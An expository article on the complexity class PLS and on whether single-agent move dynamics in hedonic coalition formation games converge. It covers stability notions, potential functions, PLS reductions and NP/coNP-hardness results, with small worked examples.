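# The complexity class PLS and the convergence of coalition formation dynamics

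## Coalition formation by single moves

Coalition formation is the study of how agents divide themselves into groups. The agents may be musicians joining orchestras, students sharing flats, or states entering a treaty organisation. Much of the theory concerns stability. A division is stable if nobody who is free to move wants to. Economists and computer scientists usually study coalition formation through hedonic games, in which each agent cares only about who is in their own group. *Hedonic Coalitions* (Greenberg and Dreze, 1980) introduced this view and two concepts of stability against moves by individuals. *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (Bogomolnaia and Jackson, 2002) supplied much of the vocabulary that the field still uses.

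Someone who knows everyone's preferences can compute a stable division and impose it, or the agents can reach one themselves by moving, one at a time, from their current groups to groups they prefer until no one can improve by moving. In some games the moves must eventually stop, which proves that a stable division exists, but this may take exponentially many moves. NP-completeness, the usual measure of computational difficulty, is a poor fit for these games because it suits problems whose solution may or may not exist. For problems in which a solution must exist because improvements cannot continue forever, computer scientists use the complexity class PLS, short for polynomial local search.

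### Hedonic games and additive utilities

A hedonic game has a finite set N of n agents. A coalition is a nonempty subset of N. A partition π divides N into disjoint coalitions, and π(i) is the coalition that contains agent i. Each agent ranks the coalitions they could belong to, and compares partitions only by their own coalition in each. In the singleton partition, every agent is alone. The grand coalition contains all n agents.

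An agent belongs to 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible coalitions, which for 30 agents is already more than 500 million, so nobody can write such rankings out in full. Most of the literature works with games that a short list of numbers describes. In an additively separable game, agent i has a value vᵢ(j) for every other agent j, and i's utility for a coalition C is the sum of i's values for its other members:

uᵢ(C) = Σ vᵢ(j), summed over all j in C other than i.

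An agent who is alone has utility 0. The whole game can be described by n(n − 1) numbers, or equivalently by a directed graph with a weight on each arrow. This description excludes some preferences, such as wanting a drummer only if a bassist comes too.

The game is symmetric if any two agents i and j value each other equally, that is, if vᵢ(j) = vⱼ(i). A single undirected weighted graph then describes the game, and an agent's utility is the total weight of the edges that join them to the rest of their coalition. Symmetry is a strong assumption because it excludes one-sided liking, and much of what follows depends on it.

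A partition meets the modest requirement of individual rationality if no agent would rather be alone. In an additively separable game, this means that every agent has utility at least 0. The singleton partition is always individually rational.

### Who may veto a move

A deviation is a move by one agent to another existing coalition, or to being alone, that the agent strictly prefers, while all other agents stay where they are. The four standard notions of stability differ only in whose consent the moving agent needs. *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games* (Gairing and Savani, 2015) describes these consent requirements as vetoes over entering and leaving.

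| Notion | Who holds a veto | What stability rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Nash stability | nobody | any deviation |
| Individual stability | members of the joined coalition | a deviation that all of them accept |
| Contractual Nash stability | members of the abandoned coalition | a deviation that all of them accept |
| Contractual individual stability (CIS) | members of both coalitions | a deviation that all members of both accept |

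Members accept a move if it leaves them no worse off. With additive utilities, when an agent i joins a coalition, the utility of each member j changes by vⱼ(i), so j objects exactly when vⱼ(i) is negative. When i leaves, j loses vⱼ(i) and objects exactly when it is positive. A single objection is enough to stop i from joining or leaving, regardless of the other members' preferences.

The appropriate rule depends on the institution. The European Union and NATO admit a new state only if all current members approve, and Brandt, Bullinger and Wilczynski (2022) use them to motivate individual stability in *Reaching Individually Stable Coalition Structures*. The opposite rule lets players join freely but requires permission to leave. Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *A Taxonomy of Myopic Stability Concepts for Hedonic Games*, give the example of criminal gangs, which may well be easier to join than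 to leave.

Each additional veto rules out some deviations, which makes stability easier to satisfy. Nash stability therefore implies individual stability and contractual Nash stability, and each of those implies CIS. Individual stability also implies individual rationality, because an agent with negative utility would rather be alone and can always move to an empty coalition, which has no members to object.

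Contractual Nash stability does not guarantee individual rationality. Sung and Dimitrov give an example with five agents, who can be pictured in a circle. Each values the next agent at 1, the previous agent at 2 and the other two at −4. In the grand coalition, each agent has utility 1 + 2 − 4 − 4 = −5 and would rather be alone, but its two neighbours value it positively and block it from leaving. The grand coalition is therefore contractually Nash stable, but it is neither individually rational nor individually stable.

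### Three agents

A small symmetric game distinguishes most of these notions. Agents a, b and c have weights ab = 3, bc = 4 and ac = −2, so b likes both of the others, who dislike each other. Three agents can be partitioned in only five ways.

| Partition | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c | Which notions it satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a}, {b}, {c} | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| {a,c}, {b} | −2 | 0 | −2 | none |
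| {a,b}, {c} | 3 | 3 | 0 | CIS |
| {b,c}, {a} | 0 | 4 | 4 | individual stability, CIS |
| {a,b,c} | 1 | 7 | 2 | all four |

In the partition {a,b}, {c}, agent b has utility 3 and would have 4 with c. Agent c would also gain if b joined it, but a would fall from 3 to 0. Under individual stability, a cannot block b's departure, so the partition is not individually stable. Under CIS, a can block it. Agent c would like to join a and b, which would raise its utility from 0 to 4 − 2 = 2, but a would drop from 3 to 1 and so blocks the entry. Agent a would not gain by joining c, and no agent would gain by moving to be alone, so the partition is CIS. It is not contractually Nash stable, because c leaves nobody behind and a cannot refuse a newcomer under that rule.

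In the partition {b,c}, {a}, agents b and c each have utility 4, and neither can gain by moving. Agent a would prefer to join them, for a utility of 3 − 2 = 1. This move would raise b's utility from 4 to 7 but lower c's from 4 to 2. The partition is individually stable, since c can block the move, but it is not Nash stable, because Nash stability does not require c's consent.

In the grand coalition the utilities are 1, 7 and 2. A player can only leave to be alone, which is worth 0, so no one wants to move. The partition is therefore Nash stable, and hence stable in the other three senses. Players a and c still lower each other's utility, but each gains more from being with b.

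### Dynamics

A dynamics is a sequence of partitions, each reached from the previous one by one permitted deviation. It depends on the game, the starting partition, the veto rule and, when several agents could move, which of them does.

The three agents start alone, and a first joins b. Both gain, and no veto applies. Under CIS, the process ends at {a,b}, {c}. If only the joined coalition has a veto, b then leaves a for c, and the process ends at {b,c}, {a}. If nobody has a veto, a can join b and c after b's move, which produces the grand coalition after three moves. The order of moves also matters. If b had joined c first, the CIS process would have ended at {b,c}, {a}.

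A sequence converges if it reaches a partition from which the rule permits no further deviation. *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (Zech and Bullinger, 2025) distinguishes possible from necessary convergence. From a given start, the dynamics possibly converges if some sequence of deviations reaches a stable partition, and it necessarily converges if every sequence is finite. Possible convergence is useful when a coordinator can tell agents when to move. Under necessary convergence, the agents reach a stable partition whatever order they move in. If necessary convergence fails, some sequence revisits a partition and can cycle forever.

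### Existence, convergence and time

Determining how hard it is for a coalition formation process to reach stability involves three questions, and answering one often leaves the others open.

Every hedonic game has a CIS partition, a result that Aziz, Brandt and Seedig (2010) credit to Coralio Ballester in *Stable partitions in additively separable hedonic games*. Partitions that are stable under the other notions may not exist, even with additive utilities. For example, the five agents in a circle have no individually stable partition. Any coalition of three or more contains two agents who are not neighbours, and each of these has utility at most 1 + 2 − 4 = −1, so each would leave to be alone. A stable partition could therefore contain only coalitions of one or two, and since five is odd, at least one agent would be alone. The next agent round the circle values that agent at 2, which is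 more than it can get in its current coalition, and the lone agent would accept it, so a permitted deviation always remains.

Sung and Dimitrov give a four-agent game that has no contractually Nash stable partition. Agents 1, 2 and 3 each value agent 4 at 1. Agent 1 values agent 3 at −2, agent 2 values agent 1 at −2, and agent 3 values agent 2 at −2. All other values are 0. If two of the first three agents share a coalition, one of them has negative utility and gains by leaving, and nobody objects because nobody values that agent positively. If all three are in separate coalitions, at least one of them can gain by joining agent 4, and nobody can object because that agent was alone.

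Deciding whether a given additively separable game has a stable partition is NP-complete for Nash stability, individual stability and contractual Nash stability, as Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues (2025) recount in *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes*. This means no known method is fast on all inputs. Bogomolnaia and Jackson showed that every symmetric additively separable game has a Nash stable partition, which is also stable in the other three senses, so the decision problem is trivial for symmetric games.

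The moves cannot end if no stable partition exists. In the circle of five, they can cycle from the partition {1,2}, {3,4}, {5}. Agent 1 leaves 2 for 5, agent 3 leaves 4 for 2, agent 5 leaves 1 for 4, agent 2 leaves 3 for 1, and agent 4 leaves 5 for 3, which restores the starting partition. Each move makes the mover better off, and the agent it joins welcomes it.

Moves can continue forever even when a stable partition exists. Brandt and colleagues built a game with seven agents who care only about the size of their coalition. It has an individually stable partition, but agents who start alone and make only moves that the joined coalition accepts can cycle without ever reaching it. A fast general test for whether moves reach stability is also unlikely to exist. Zech and Bullinger proved that, for additively separable games under any of the three rules other than CIS, it is NP-hard to decide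 whether some sequence of moves from a given start reaches stability, and coNP-hard to decide whether all sequences do.

CIS is the only one of the four rules under which the moves always end. Each permitted move makes the mover better off and nobody worse off, so no partition can recur, and there are only finitely many partitions. In symmetric games, the moves end under all four rules because each partition has a number, called a potential, that rises with every permitted move.

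Finiteness alone gives only a weak bound on the number of moves. Ten agents have 115,975 partitions and twenty have about 52 trillion, and nothing so far rules out a sequence of improving moves that passes through a large share of them. Convergence is usually considered fast if it takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the size of the input.

The question also has two versions: how many moves the agents need, and how much computation it takes to find a stable partition by any method. If the moves always ended after polynomially many steps, a computer could find a stable partition quickly by simulating them. Each step would take little computation, since each of the n agents has at most n places to go. The converse does not hold, because the agents may keep moving for a very long time even in a game where a stable partition can be computed directly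 from the full list of values. Aziz and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm that does this for CIS in additively separable games.

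## Stating the search for stability as a PLS problem

Every symmetric additively separable game has a Nash stable partition, so the decision problem to which NP-completeness would apply, whether such a partition exists, is trivial. The difficulty lies in finding one, and measuring that difficulty requires a class of search problems that always have a solution.

### Problems that always have a solution

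In a search problem, an algorithm receives an input and must output a solution or correctly report that there is none. The search version of NP contains the problems whose solutions are short and quick to check. TFNP, short for total functional NP, contains those in which every input has at least one solution. Factoring is an example, because every whole number has a factorisation and multiplication quickly confirms it. Another is finding a Nash stable partition of a symmetric game, where a partition is short to write down and can be checked by comparing each agent's utility with what the agent could get elsewhere. Without symmetry, some games have no stable partition, so the search is no longer total and NP-completeness is again the right measure of its difficulty.

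The next step would be to show that a stability problem is as hard as every other problem in TFNP, but no problem is known to have that property. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2018) explains why. Every problem in NP has a program that checks proposed solutions, so a generic complete problem can take that program as part of its input. Problems in TFNP have no known common reason for having solutions. For example, factorisations exist because of number theory, while mixed equilibria in two-player games exist because of topology.

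Researchers therefore divide TFNP according to the argument that guarantees a solution. PPP relies on the pigeonhole principle, while PLS relies on the fact that every finite directed graph without cycles has a sink, a vertex with no outgoing arrow. In a symmetric game, the vertices are the partitions, the arrows are the deviations, and the sinks are the Nash stable partitions. A short list of weights describes this graph, but the graph is exponentially large, so an algorithm cannot efficiently check every vertex.

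### The definition

PLS is older than TFNP. Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1988) defined it in *How Easy Is Local Search?* to study local search, a practical method that starts from some solution to an optimisation problem, such as a route for a travelling salesman, and makes small improvements until none remains. In practice it usually stopped quickly, but for many problems nobody could prove that it always would. A question from Donald Knuth about matrices prompted the work. Finding the best solution to Knuth's problem was NP-complete, but any local optimum was good enough for the intended use. Similarly, agents in a stable partition have no reason to move even if another partition scores higher.

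In the definition, each input x comes with three things:

- a finite set of solutions, each a string whose length is at most polynomial in the length of x;
- a score for each solution, which is a nonnegative integer to maximise or minimise;
- a neighbourhood for each solution, which is the set of solutions that one small change can produce.

The problem belongs to PLS if three polynomial-time algorithms exist. Algorithm A takes an instance x and produces some solution. Algorithm B checks whether a given string is a solution and, if so, computes its score. Algorithm C takes a solution and either returns a neighbour with a strictly better score or reports that there is none. A solution for which C reports none is a local optimum, and any local optimum is a correct answer.

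Running A once and then C repeatedly gives what Johnson and colleagues call the standard algorithm. It must stop, because each step improves the score and there are finitely many solutions. This also proves that a local optimum exists. The definition limits the time each step takes but not the number of steps.

A problem can belong to PLS without being hard. Johnson and colleagues point out that every search problem with a polynomial-time algorithm fits the definition. One can make the algorithm's output the only solution and give it an empty neighbourhood, so that it is a local optimum. To show that a problem is hard, one has to prove that it is PLS-complete.

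### Filling in the parts for Nash stability

The game with agents a, b and c and weights ab = 3, bc = 4 and ac = −2 is small enough to write out in full.

| Part | Any symmetric game | The three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Input | the weights, in binary | 3, 4, −2 |
| Solutions | all partitions of the n agents | five partitions |
| Score | total weight of the pairs who share a coalition | 0 for the singletons, −2 for {a,c}, {b}, 3 for {a,b}, {c}, 4 for {b,c}, {a}, 5 for {a,b,c} |
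| Neighbours | partitions that differ by one agent's move | {a,b}, {c} has all four other partitions as neighbours |
| Algorithm A | return the singleton partition | {a}, {b}, {c} |
| Algorithm B | add up the weights inside coalitions | {a,b}, {c} scores 3 |
| Algorithm C | try every move of every agent and return the first that the agent prefers | from {a,b}, {c}, return {b,c}, {a} |

Scores must be nonnegative, but the partition {a,c}, {b} scores −2. Adding 2 to every score solves this without changing any comparison. In general, one can add the sum of the absolute values of the negative weights to every score.

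When one agent moves, the score changes by exactly that agent's gain in utility. A partition therefore has a better neighbour exactly when some agent wants to move, so the local optima are the Nash stable partitions. If C tries the agents in alphabetical order, the standard algorithm goes from the singletons to the grand coalition in three moves, with scores of 0, 3, 4 and 5. The grand coalition is the only local optimum. Starting from {a,c}, {b}, the agents could pass through all five partitions if a first leaves c to be alone and the same three moves follow.

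Suppose n agents are partitioned into k coalitions, s of which contain only one agent. An agent who shares a coalition can join any of the k − 1 others or be alone, which gives k moves, while an agent who is already alone has k − 1. There are therefore nk − s moves for C to try. For {a,b}, {c} this gives 3 × 2 − 1 = 5 moves but only four neighbours, because the partition is the same whether a or b leaves to be alone. The number of moves is largest for the singleton partition, at n(n − 1), which is 90 for ten agents and 380 for twenty.

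C can try all these moves quickly. For each agent, it goes through the other n − 1 agents once and adds each weight to a running total for that other agent's coalition, which takes n(n − 1) additions for the whole partition. The partition also takes little space to store. With 30 agents, a five-bit label is enough to identify each agent's coalition, for 150 bits in all.

For the other stability notions, the neighbourhood contains only the partitions that an agent can reach without a veto. The solutions, the score and the starting partition can stay the same.

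CIS needs more care in games that are not symmetric, where the sum of all utilities can serve as the score. A move can raise this sum while harming the mover, if the other agents gain enough. The mover would not choose such a move, so the neighbourhood must contain only moves that the mover prefers. Otherwise C could return an improvement on a partition that is already stable.

Restrictions on who may form a coalition also limit the choice of initial partition. In *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication* (2016), a coalition is feasible only if its members are connected in a given network. Algorithm A must then produce a feasible partition, and the singleton partition is still feasible.

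### Reductions and completeness

Johnson and colleagues compare two PLS problems L and K using a reduction from L to K, which consists of two polynomial-time functions, f and g. The function f maps each input x of L to an input f(x) of K. The function g maps x and a solution of f(x) to a solution of x. If the solution of f(x) is a local optimum, g must return a local optimum of x.

A fast algorithm for K then gives a fast algorithm for L. We compute f(x), use the algorithm for K to find a local optimum of f(x), and apply g to turn it into a local optimum of x. Since the algorithm for K may return any local optimum of f(x), g must work for all of them, though it does not have to produce every local optimum of x.

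A problem is PLS-complete if it belongs to PLS and every problem in PLS reduces to it. A polynomial-time algorithm for one PLS-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in PLS. Reductions can be chained, so we can prove that a stability problem in PLS is complete by reducing one known complete problem to it. A reduction in the other direction proves only that the stability problem is no harder than the known one.

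FLIP was the first problem shown to be PLS-complete. An instance is a Boolean circuit, and a solution is a string of values for the circuit's input bits. The score is the circuit's output read as a binary number, and two strings are neighbours if they differ in exactly one bit. A circuit with 30 inputs has more than a billion solutions, but each has only 30 neighbours.

Johnson and colleagues proved that FLIP is complete by simulating the steps of any other local search with single-bit changes. Each step in FLIP changes only one bit, whereas algorithm C may return a neighbour that differs from the current solution in many bits. Their construction therefore stores two copies of the current solution and two control bits. The search overwrites the second copy with the better neighbour one bit at a time, changes the control bits, and then overwrites the first copy. The original scores are multiplied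 by a factor large enough to fit all these small steps between one score and the next, so every bit change improves the score. A circuit computes the enlarged score.

FLIP remains complete even with circuits much simpler than those in the original proof. Scheder and Tantow (2025), in *Lexicographic PLS-complete problems*, proved this for circuits in which each output bit is determined by a single "or" of at most four inputs or their negations.

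Local max-cut is closer to coalition formation. The input is a graph with weighted edges, and a solution splits the vertices into two sides. An edge is cut if its endpoints are on different sides, and the score is the total weight of the cut edges. Two solutions are neighbours if moving one vertex to the other side turns one into the other. A local optimum need not be the best cut. In a square with four edges of weight 1, putting two adjacent vertices on each side cuts two edges, and moving any single vertex still leaves two edges cut, but putting opposite corners together cuts all four.

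Schäffer and Yannakakis (1991) proved that local max-cut is PLS-complete. Johnson and colleagues had thought this unlikely for problems with such simple steps, because checking a local optimum takes so little computation. Elsässer and Tscheuschner (2010) later showed that local max-cut is complete even if no vertex has more than five edges. With at most three edges per vertex, local search always stops after O(n²) steps.

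Local max-cut also gives a simple example of a reduction. In a party affiliation game, each agent chooses one of two coalitions and wants to maximize the total weight of its edges to agents in the same coalition. The function f changes the sign of every weight, and g leaves the split unchanged. An agent gains by changing sides exactly when the move increases the weight of the original cut, so the stable outcomes are the locally optimal cuts.

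This reduction fails for hedonic games that allow any number of coalitions. Gairing and Savani observe that if all the weights are negative, the singleton partition is Nash stable, so finding a stable partition is trivial. A hardness proof for these games has to prevent agents from moving into additional coalitions.

Researchers have also used PLS to study other games in which an equilibrium always exists. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004) proved that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete in general for congestion games, in which the cost of a resource depends on how many players use it. *Compensation Design* (2026) reduced local max-cut to an equilibrium problem in which the solutions are sets of agents and a solution's neighbours are the sets that can result from one agent's deviation.

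### Why these problems are unlikely to be NP-hard

PLS-complete problems are the hardest in PLS, but they are almost certainly not NP-hard, because if one were, NP would equal coNP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" has one. Satisfiability, the question of whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true, is NP-complete. A satisfying assignment proves a "yes", but no general form of short proof is known for a "no". Most researchers believe that none exists and that NP and coNP therefore differ.

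Suppose satisfiability reduced to finding a Nash stable partition of a symmetric game. Then one polynomial-time function would turn each formula into a game, and another would turn any stable partition of that game into a satisfying assignment, or into the answer "no" if the formula had none.

The game built from an unsatisfiable formula still has a stable partition, and that partition would be a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. To check the proof, a computer would construct the game, use algorithm C to confirm that the partition is stable, and apply the second function to see that the answer is "no". All three steps take polynomial time, so every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time. Because satisfiability is NP-complete, NP would then equal coNP.

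Johnson and colleagues proved this for every problem in PLS, and for a broader kind of reduction that may solve the PLS problem many times. A proof that the answer is "no" is then a record of the whole computation, including every local optimum it used. The argument relies only on solutions existing and being quick to check, so it applies to all of TFNP.

The conclusion depends on the unproved belief that NP and coNP differ. Proving this would also prove P ≠ NP. That problem was still open in late November 2026, when *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) discussed the proof of an algebraic analogue.

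### Common mistakes

Some potentials are too long to serve as scores. Suppose a proof that a dynamics always ends uses a potential with one binary digit for each possible coalition. With 30 agents, this number has more than a billion digits. The proof still establishes that a stable partition exists, but it does not place the search in PLS, because algorithm B cannot write the score down in polynomial time. A potential with one short entry per agent can serve as a score, because B can join the entries into a single number of moderate length.

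The limit applies only to the number of digits in the score, so PLS allows weights of 40 bits, which can exceed a trillion. Without large weights, many of these problems would be easy. If all weights are integers between −10 and 10, the scores of n agents lie between −5n(n − 1) and 5n(n − 1). Each move raises the score by at least 1, so the agents stop after at most 10n(n − 1) moves, which is 8,700 for 30 agents. Fractional weights are no obstacle, since multiplying them all by a common denominator makes them integers.

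Neighbourhoods can also be too large to search exhaustively. If any group of agents may leave together and form a new coalition whenever all of them gain, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups. Size alone does not rule out membership in PLS, because C needs to find only one improvement and may be able to do so without checking every group. For group moves, however, finding even one improvement can be NP-hard.

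To see why, take n people who value each friend among them at 1 and each non-friend at −n, and choose a number k of at least 3. For each person, add a partner, and let the two start as a coalition. The members of each pair value each other at k − 2, and a partner and anyone outside the pair value each other at −n. No partner can gain by leaving, since k − 2 is the most a partner can get. A group of the original people all gain by forming a coalition exactly when they are at least k mutual friends, which gives each of them utility k − 1 or more. Finding k mutual friends in a network is the clique problem, which is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm C for group moves would imply P = NP.

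People also confuse finding any local optimum with finding the one that a particular start leads to, which can be much harder. Johnson and colleagues give an extreme example. Number the truth assignments of a formula with n variables from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, and suppose that assignment 0 does not satisfy it. Each assignment s > 0 has one neighbour, s − 1. The score to be minimised is 0 if s satisfies the formula and s otherwise. The standard algorithm starts at 2ⁿ − 1 and counts down until it meets a satisfying assignment or reaches 0. Predicting where it stops is NP-hard, because it would settle whether the formula is satisfiable. Yet assignment 0 is always a local optimum, so finding some local optimum requires no search.

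This does not conflict with the argument about NP and coNP, because algorithm C can quickly confirm that a solution is a local optimum but not that the search from a given start ends there.

*A Parameterized-Complexity Framework for Finding Local Optima* (Ganian, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three tasks. The first, which is the PLS problem, is to find any local optimum by any method. The second is to find the local optimum that a fixed rule for choosing improvements reaches from a given start. The third is to find a sequence of improvements from a given start to any local optimum, with a free choice at each step. In coalition formation, a coordinator who can tell agents when to move but cannot assign them to groups faces the third task.

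Finding a local optimum can be much easier than reaching one by local search. *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP* (2026) describes a problem that a polynomial-time algorithm solves optimally, although local search from some starting points takes exponentially many steps no matter which improvements it chooses.

The dynamics may even be unable to reach a particular stable partition. For the three agents, the grand coalition is a correct answer to the PLS problem for CIS, but agents who start alone never reach it under that rule.

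## Testing whether the dynamics have a potential

The usual way to place a coalition formation dynamics in PLS is to find a score for each partition that increases with every permitted move and can be computed in polynomial time. The stable partitions are then exactly the local optima. Finding a permitted move is rarely difficult when agents move one at a time.

Without the condition on computing time, the test would only restate that the moves always end. If a dynamics can never cycle, each partition can be assigned the length of the longest sequence of permitted moves that ends there. A further move makes that sequence one step longer, so the number rises. In the symmetric game with agents a, b and c and no vetoes, {a,c}, {b} gets 0, the singletons 1, {a,b}, {c} 2, {b,c}, {a} 3 and the grand coalition 4. With twenty agents, this calculation could require tracing moves among trillions of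 partitions. *Coordination Games on Weighted Directed Graphs* (2019) credits Monderer and Shapley with the general result that, in a finite game, every sequence of improving moves is finite exactly when outcomes can be assigned numbers that rise with each such move.

A potential can also limit the number of moves. If its values lie between L and H, and every move raises it by at least δ, the agents make at most (H − L)/δ moves. When this ratio is polynomial in the size of the input, the agents themselves reach stability quickly, so knowing that the problem is in PLS adds little.

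### Symmetry or consent

In a symmetric game, the potential is the total weight W of the pairs who share a coalition. Suppose agent i leaves a coalition whose other members are A and joins a coalition B. Only pairs that include i change. W loses the weights between i and A and gains those between i and B:

W(after) − W(before) = Σ v(i,j) over j in B − Σ v(i,j) over j in A = uᵢ(after) − uᵢ(before).

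W therefore rises by exactly the mover's gain. In the three-agent game, gains of 3, 1 and 1 raise W from 0 to 3, then 4, then 5. The sum of all utilities, which counts each pair twice, works equally well as a potential.

The proof does not involve anyone's consent, so it covers all four veto rules. Gairing and Savani also use it for majority votes and for a rule that admits a newcomer whenever the members' values for that agent sum to at least zero. The proof gives PLS membership but no polynomial bound, because the weights can be exponentially large in the length of the input.

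*Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* (Suksompong, 2018) extends the argument from pairs to teams of any size. Every team of agents has a value, and an agent's utility is the total value of the teams within their coalition that include them. For example, a singer, a drummer and a bassist can be worth something as a trio but nothing in pairs. The potential is the total value of all teams whose members are in the same coalition. An agent's move adds or removes only teams that include that agent from this total, so the potential again rises by the mover's gain.

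A coalition of 30 contains more than a billion teams, so this formula does not always give PLS membership. It does give membership if the input lists the teams with nonzero values, because a computer can go through the list. The sum also simplifies if everyone in a coalition of k agents has the same utility f(k), as when diners care only about a restaurant's price for a party of their size. A coalition of k then contributes f(1) + f(2) + … + f(k). The agents' moves depend only on how they rank the sizes, so we can replace each f(k) with its rank, a whole number from 1 to n. The potential then lies between n and n² and rises by at least 1 with each move, so the agents stop after at most n(n − 1) moves.

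Symmetry does not guarantee a potential for every kind of utility. In a fractional hedonic game, an agent's utility is the sum of their values for the other members divided by the size of the coalition. Brandt and colleagues constructed symmetric fractional games with no individually stable partition, so the dynamics for individual stability and Nash stability have no potential in these games. *Stability in Random Hedonic Games* (2024) notes that Nash stable partitions exist in symmetric fractional games if all values are 0 or 1.

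Under CIS, the dynamics have a potential even without symmetry, because the affected agents must consent to each move. Each move makes the mover better off and nobody worse off, so it raises the sum of all utilities in any game with numerical utilities, including fractional games. The problem of finding a stable outcome is therefore in PLS whenever the utilities can be computed in polynomial time. Dividing by coalition sizes adds little to the length of the numbers. For 30 agents whose values are whole numbers, a common denominator adds only 13 digits.

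Having the sum of utilities as a potential does not by itself guarantee that CIS moves end quickly, because a mover may gain very little compared with the range of the sum.

### When one agent chases another

Without symmetry or consent, the dynamics can cycle with only two agents. Suppose agent a values b at 1, and b values a at −1. Then a gains by joining b when they are apart, and b gains by leaving when they are together. Under Nash stability, these two moves alternate forever. No potential exists, because it would have to be both higher and lower when they are together than when they are apart.

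The sum of utilities is 0 in both partitions, because a's gain is always b's loss. A veto on entry stops the chase, since b can refuse to let a in. Under CIS, agents who start apart therefore stay apart, and agents who start together stay together because a can refuse to let b leave. With a veto only on leaving, a joins b and then refuses to let b leave, so the process ends with b's utility at −1.

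Some cycles are avoidable. Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe (2023), in *Single-Agent Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, give a three-agent example for individual stability. Agent 1 values agent 2 at 1, agent 2 values agent 3 at 1, agent 3 values agent 1 at 1, and all other values are 0, so no agent objects to a newcomer. Starting from {1,2}, {3}, agent 2 can leave agent 1 for agent 3, then agent 3 can leave agent 2 for agent 1, and then agent 1 can leave agent 3 for agent 2, which restores the starting partition. But if agent 3 instead joins the other two at the start, all three have utility 1, the most they can get, and the process ends.

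This process possibly converges but does not necessarily converge, whereas the chase under Nash stability cannot converge. A potential guarantees necessary convergence from every starting partition, so a single cycle shows that no potential exists. Even with a cycle, there may still be a way to coordinate the moves so that the process converges.

### From one cycle to a hardness theorem

Zech and Bullinger derived the NP-hardness of possible convergence from a general theorem that needs only one game with unavoidable cycling. Suppose that, under a given stability rule, a class contains a game with a starting partition from which every sequence of permitted moves continues forever. Then it is NP-hard to decide, for an arbitrary game in that class and an arbitrary starting partition, whether any sequence of moves reaches a stable partition. The theorem covers additively separable games, fractional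 games, and a variant of fractional games in which agents average their values over only the other members of their coalition.

The theorem applies to rules that are at least as strict as Nash stability and at most as strict as CIS, and that meet two further conditions. Whether a rule permits a move must depend on how the utilities of the agents involved change, regardless of who they are. A rule that permits one move must also permit any move that is at least as favourable, under a precise comparison that accounts for the number of agents affected. The two-agent chase is a suitable example for Nash stability because each partition permits exactly one move, so the process cannot end.

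A companion theorem shows that necessary convergence is coNP-hard to decide. It requires a game and a starting partition from which the moves can cycle, with some agent who starts alone and whose removal from the game would force every sequence of moves to end. The chase again qualifies, because removing either agent leaves the other with nowhere to go. More generally, we can get a suitable example from any game whose moves can cycle when everyone starts alone, by removing agents one at a time until cycling is no longer possible and then putting the last one back.

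Zech and Bullinger also studied rules that replace vetoes with votes. An agent can move only if at least a fraction q_out of the agents it leaves and a fraction q_in of the agents it joins support the move, not counting those who are indifferent. Setting each quota to 0 or 1 gives the four standard rules, and setting both to 1 gives CIS. Both hardness results hold for every pair of quotas except when both are 1.

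A game with nine agents shows why it matters if even one objector can be outvoted. Agents 1 to 7 stand in a circle. Each values the two agents just behind it at 1, the third agent behind it at −3 and the other three in the circle at 0. Each also values the remaining two agents, g and h, at 1. Agents g and h are indifferent to everyone. The starting partition is {g,1,2,3}, {h,4,5,6,7}. Agent 7 has utility 1 + 1 − 3 + 1 = 0 and would have utility 1 if it joined g's coalition. Nobody objects to its departure, and the agents it joins vote two to one in favour. The next moves follow the same pattern.

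| Mover | Coalition it joins | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | {g,1,2,3} | 1, 2 | 3 |
| 3 | {h,4,5,6} | 4, 5 | 6 |
| 6 | {g,7,1,2} | 7, 1 | 2 |
| 2 | {h,3,4,5} | 3, 4 | 5 |

Only one agent wants to move at each stage, so the cycle is unavoidable if leaving requires full support but entry requires only a majority. If entry also required full support, agent 3 would block the first move and the starting partition would be stable. Higher entry quotas need larger games. For a quota of 99%, the construction uses 203 agents, and 99 votes in favor outweigh the single objection. A similar construction with three coalitions covers departures that need less than full support.

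### How the hardness proof works

The proofs of both theorems use a reduction from exact cover by 3-sets, an NP-complete problem. The input is a list of sets with three elements each, and the question is whether some of the sets together contain every element exactly once. For example, with elements 1 to 6 and sets {1,2,3}, {2,3,4} and {4,5,6}, the first and last sets form an exact cover.

The game has an agent for each element, an agent for each set, and a host for each set that an exact cover would need, which is two in the example. The set agents start in a coalition with an agent α, and an agent β starts in a coalition with an agent γ. Element agents can join the hosts in any combination. A set agent gains by leaving α for a host only if the host is with exactly the three element agents for that set. After the set agent joins, nobody enters or leaves that coalition.

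Agent β wants to join α but dislikes the set agents there. Given the values, β gains from this move only after the number of set agents that have left reaches the number of hosts. Each element agent can be with only one host, so the sets whose agents have left are disjoint, and together they contain every element. Agent β can therefore leave γ if and only if an exact cover exists.

For possible convergence, the construction adds a game that always cycles, with one copy of the machinery above for each coalition in that game's starting partition. If an exact cover exists, each β can leave its γ, and each γ can then join its assigned coalition. The coalition's members value γ so highly that none of them wants to leave, and γ also wants to stay, so the cycling stops. If there is no exact cover, no γ ever becomes free and the cycling continues. So some sequence reaches stability exactly when an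 exact cover exists.

For necessary convergence, one copy is enough, and the presence of agent γ makes cycling possible. If an exact cover exists, β can leave γ on its own, and a cycle can begin. Otherwise γ stays with β, and every sequence of moves ends. Deciding whether every sequence ends is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether no exact cover exists, which is coNP-complete.

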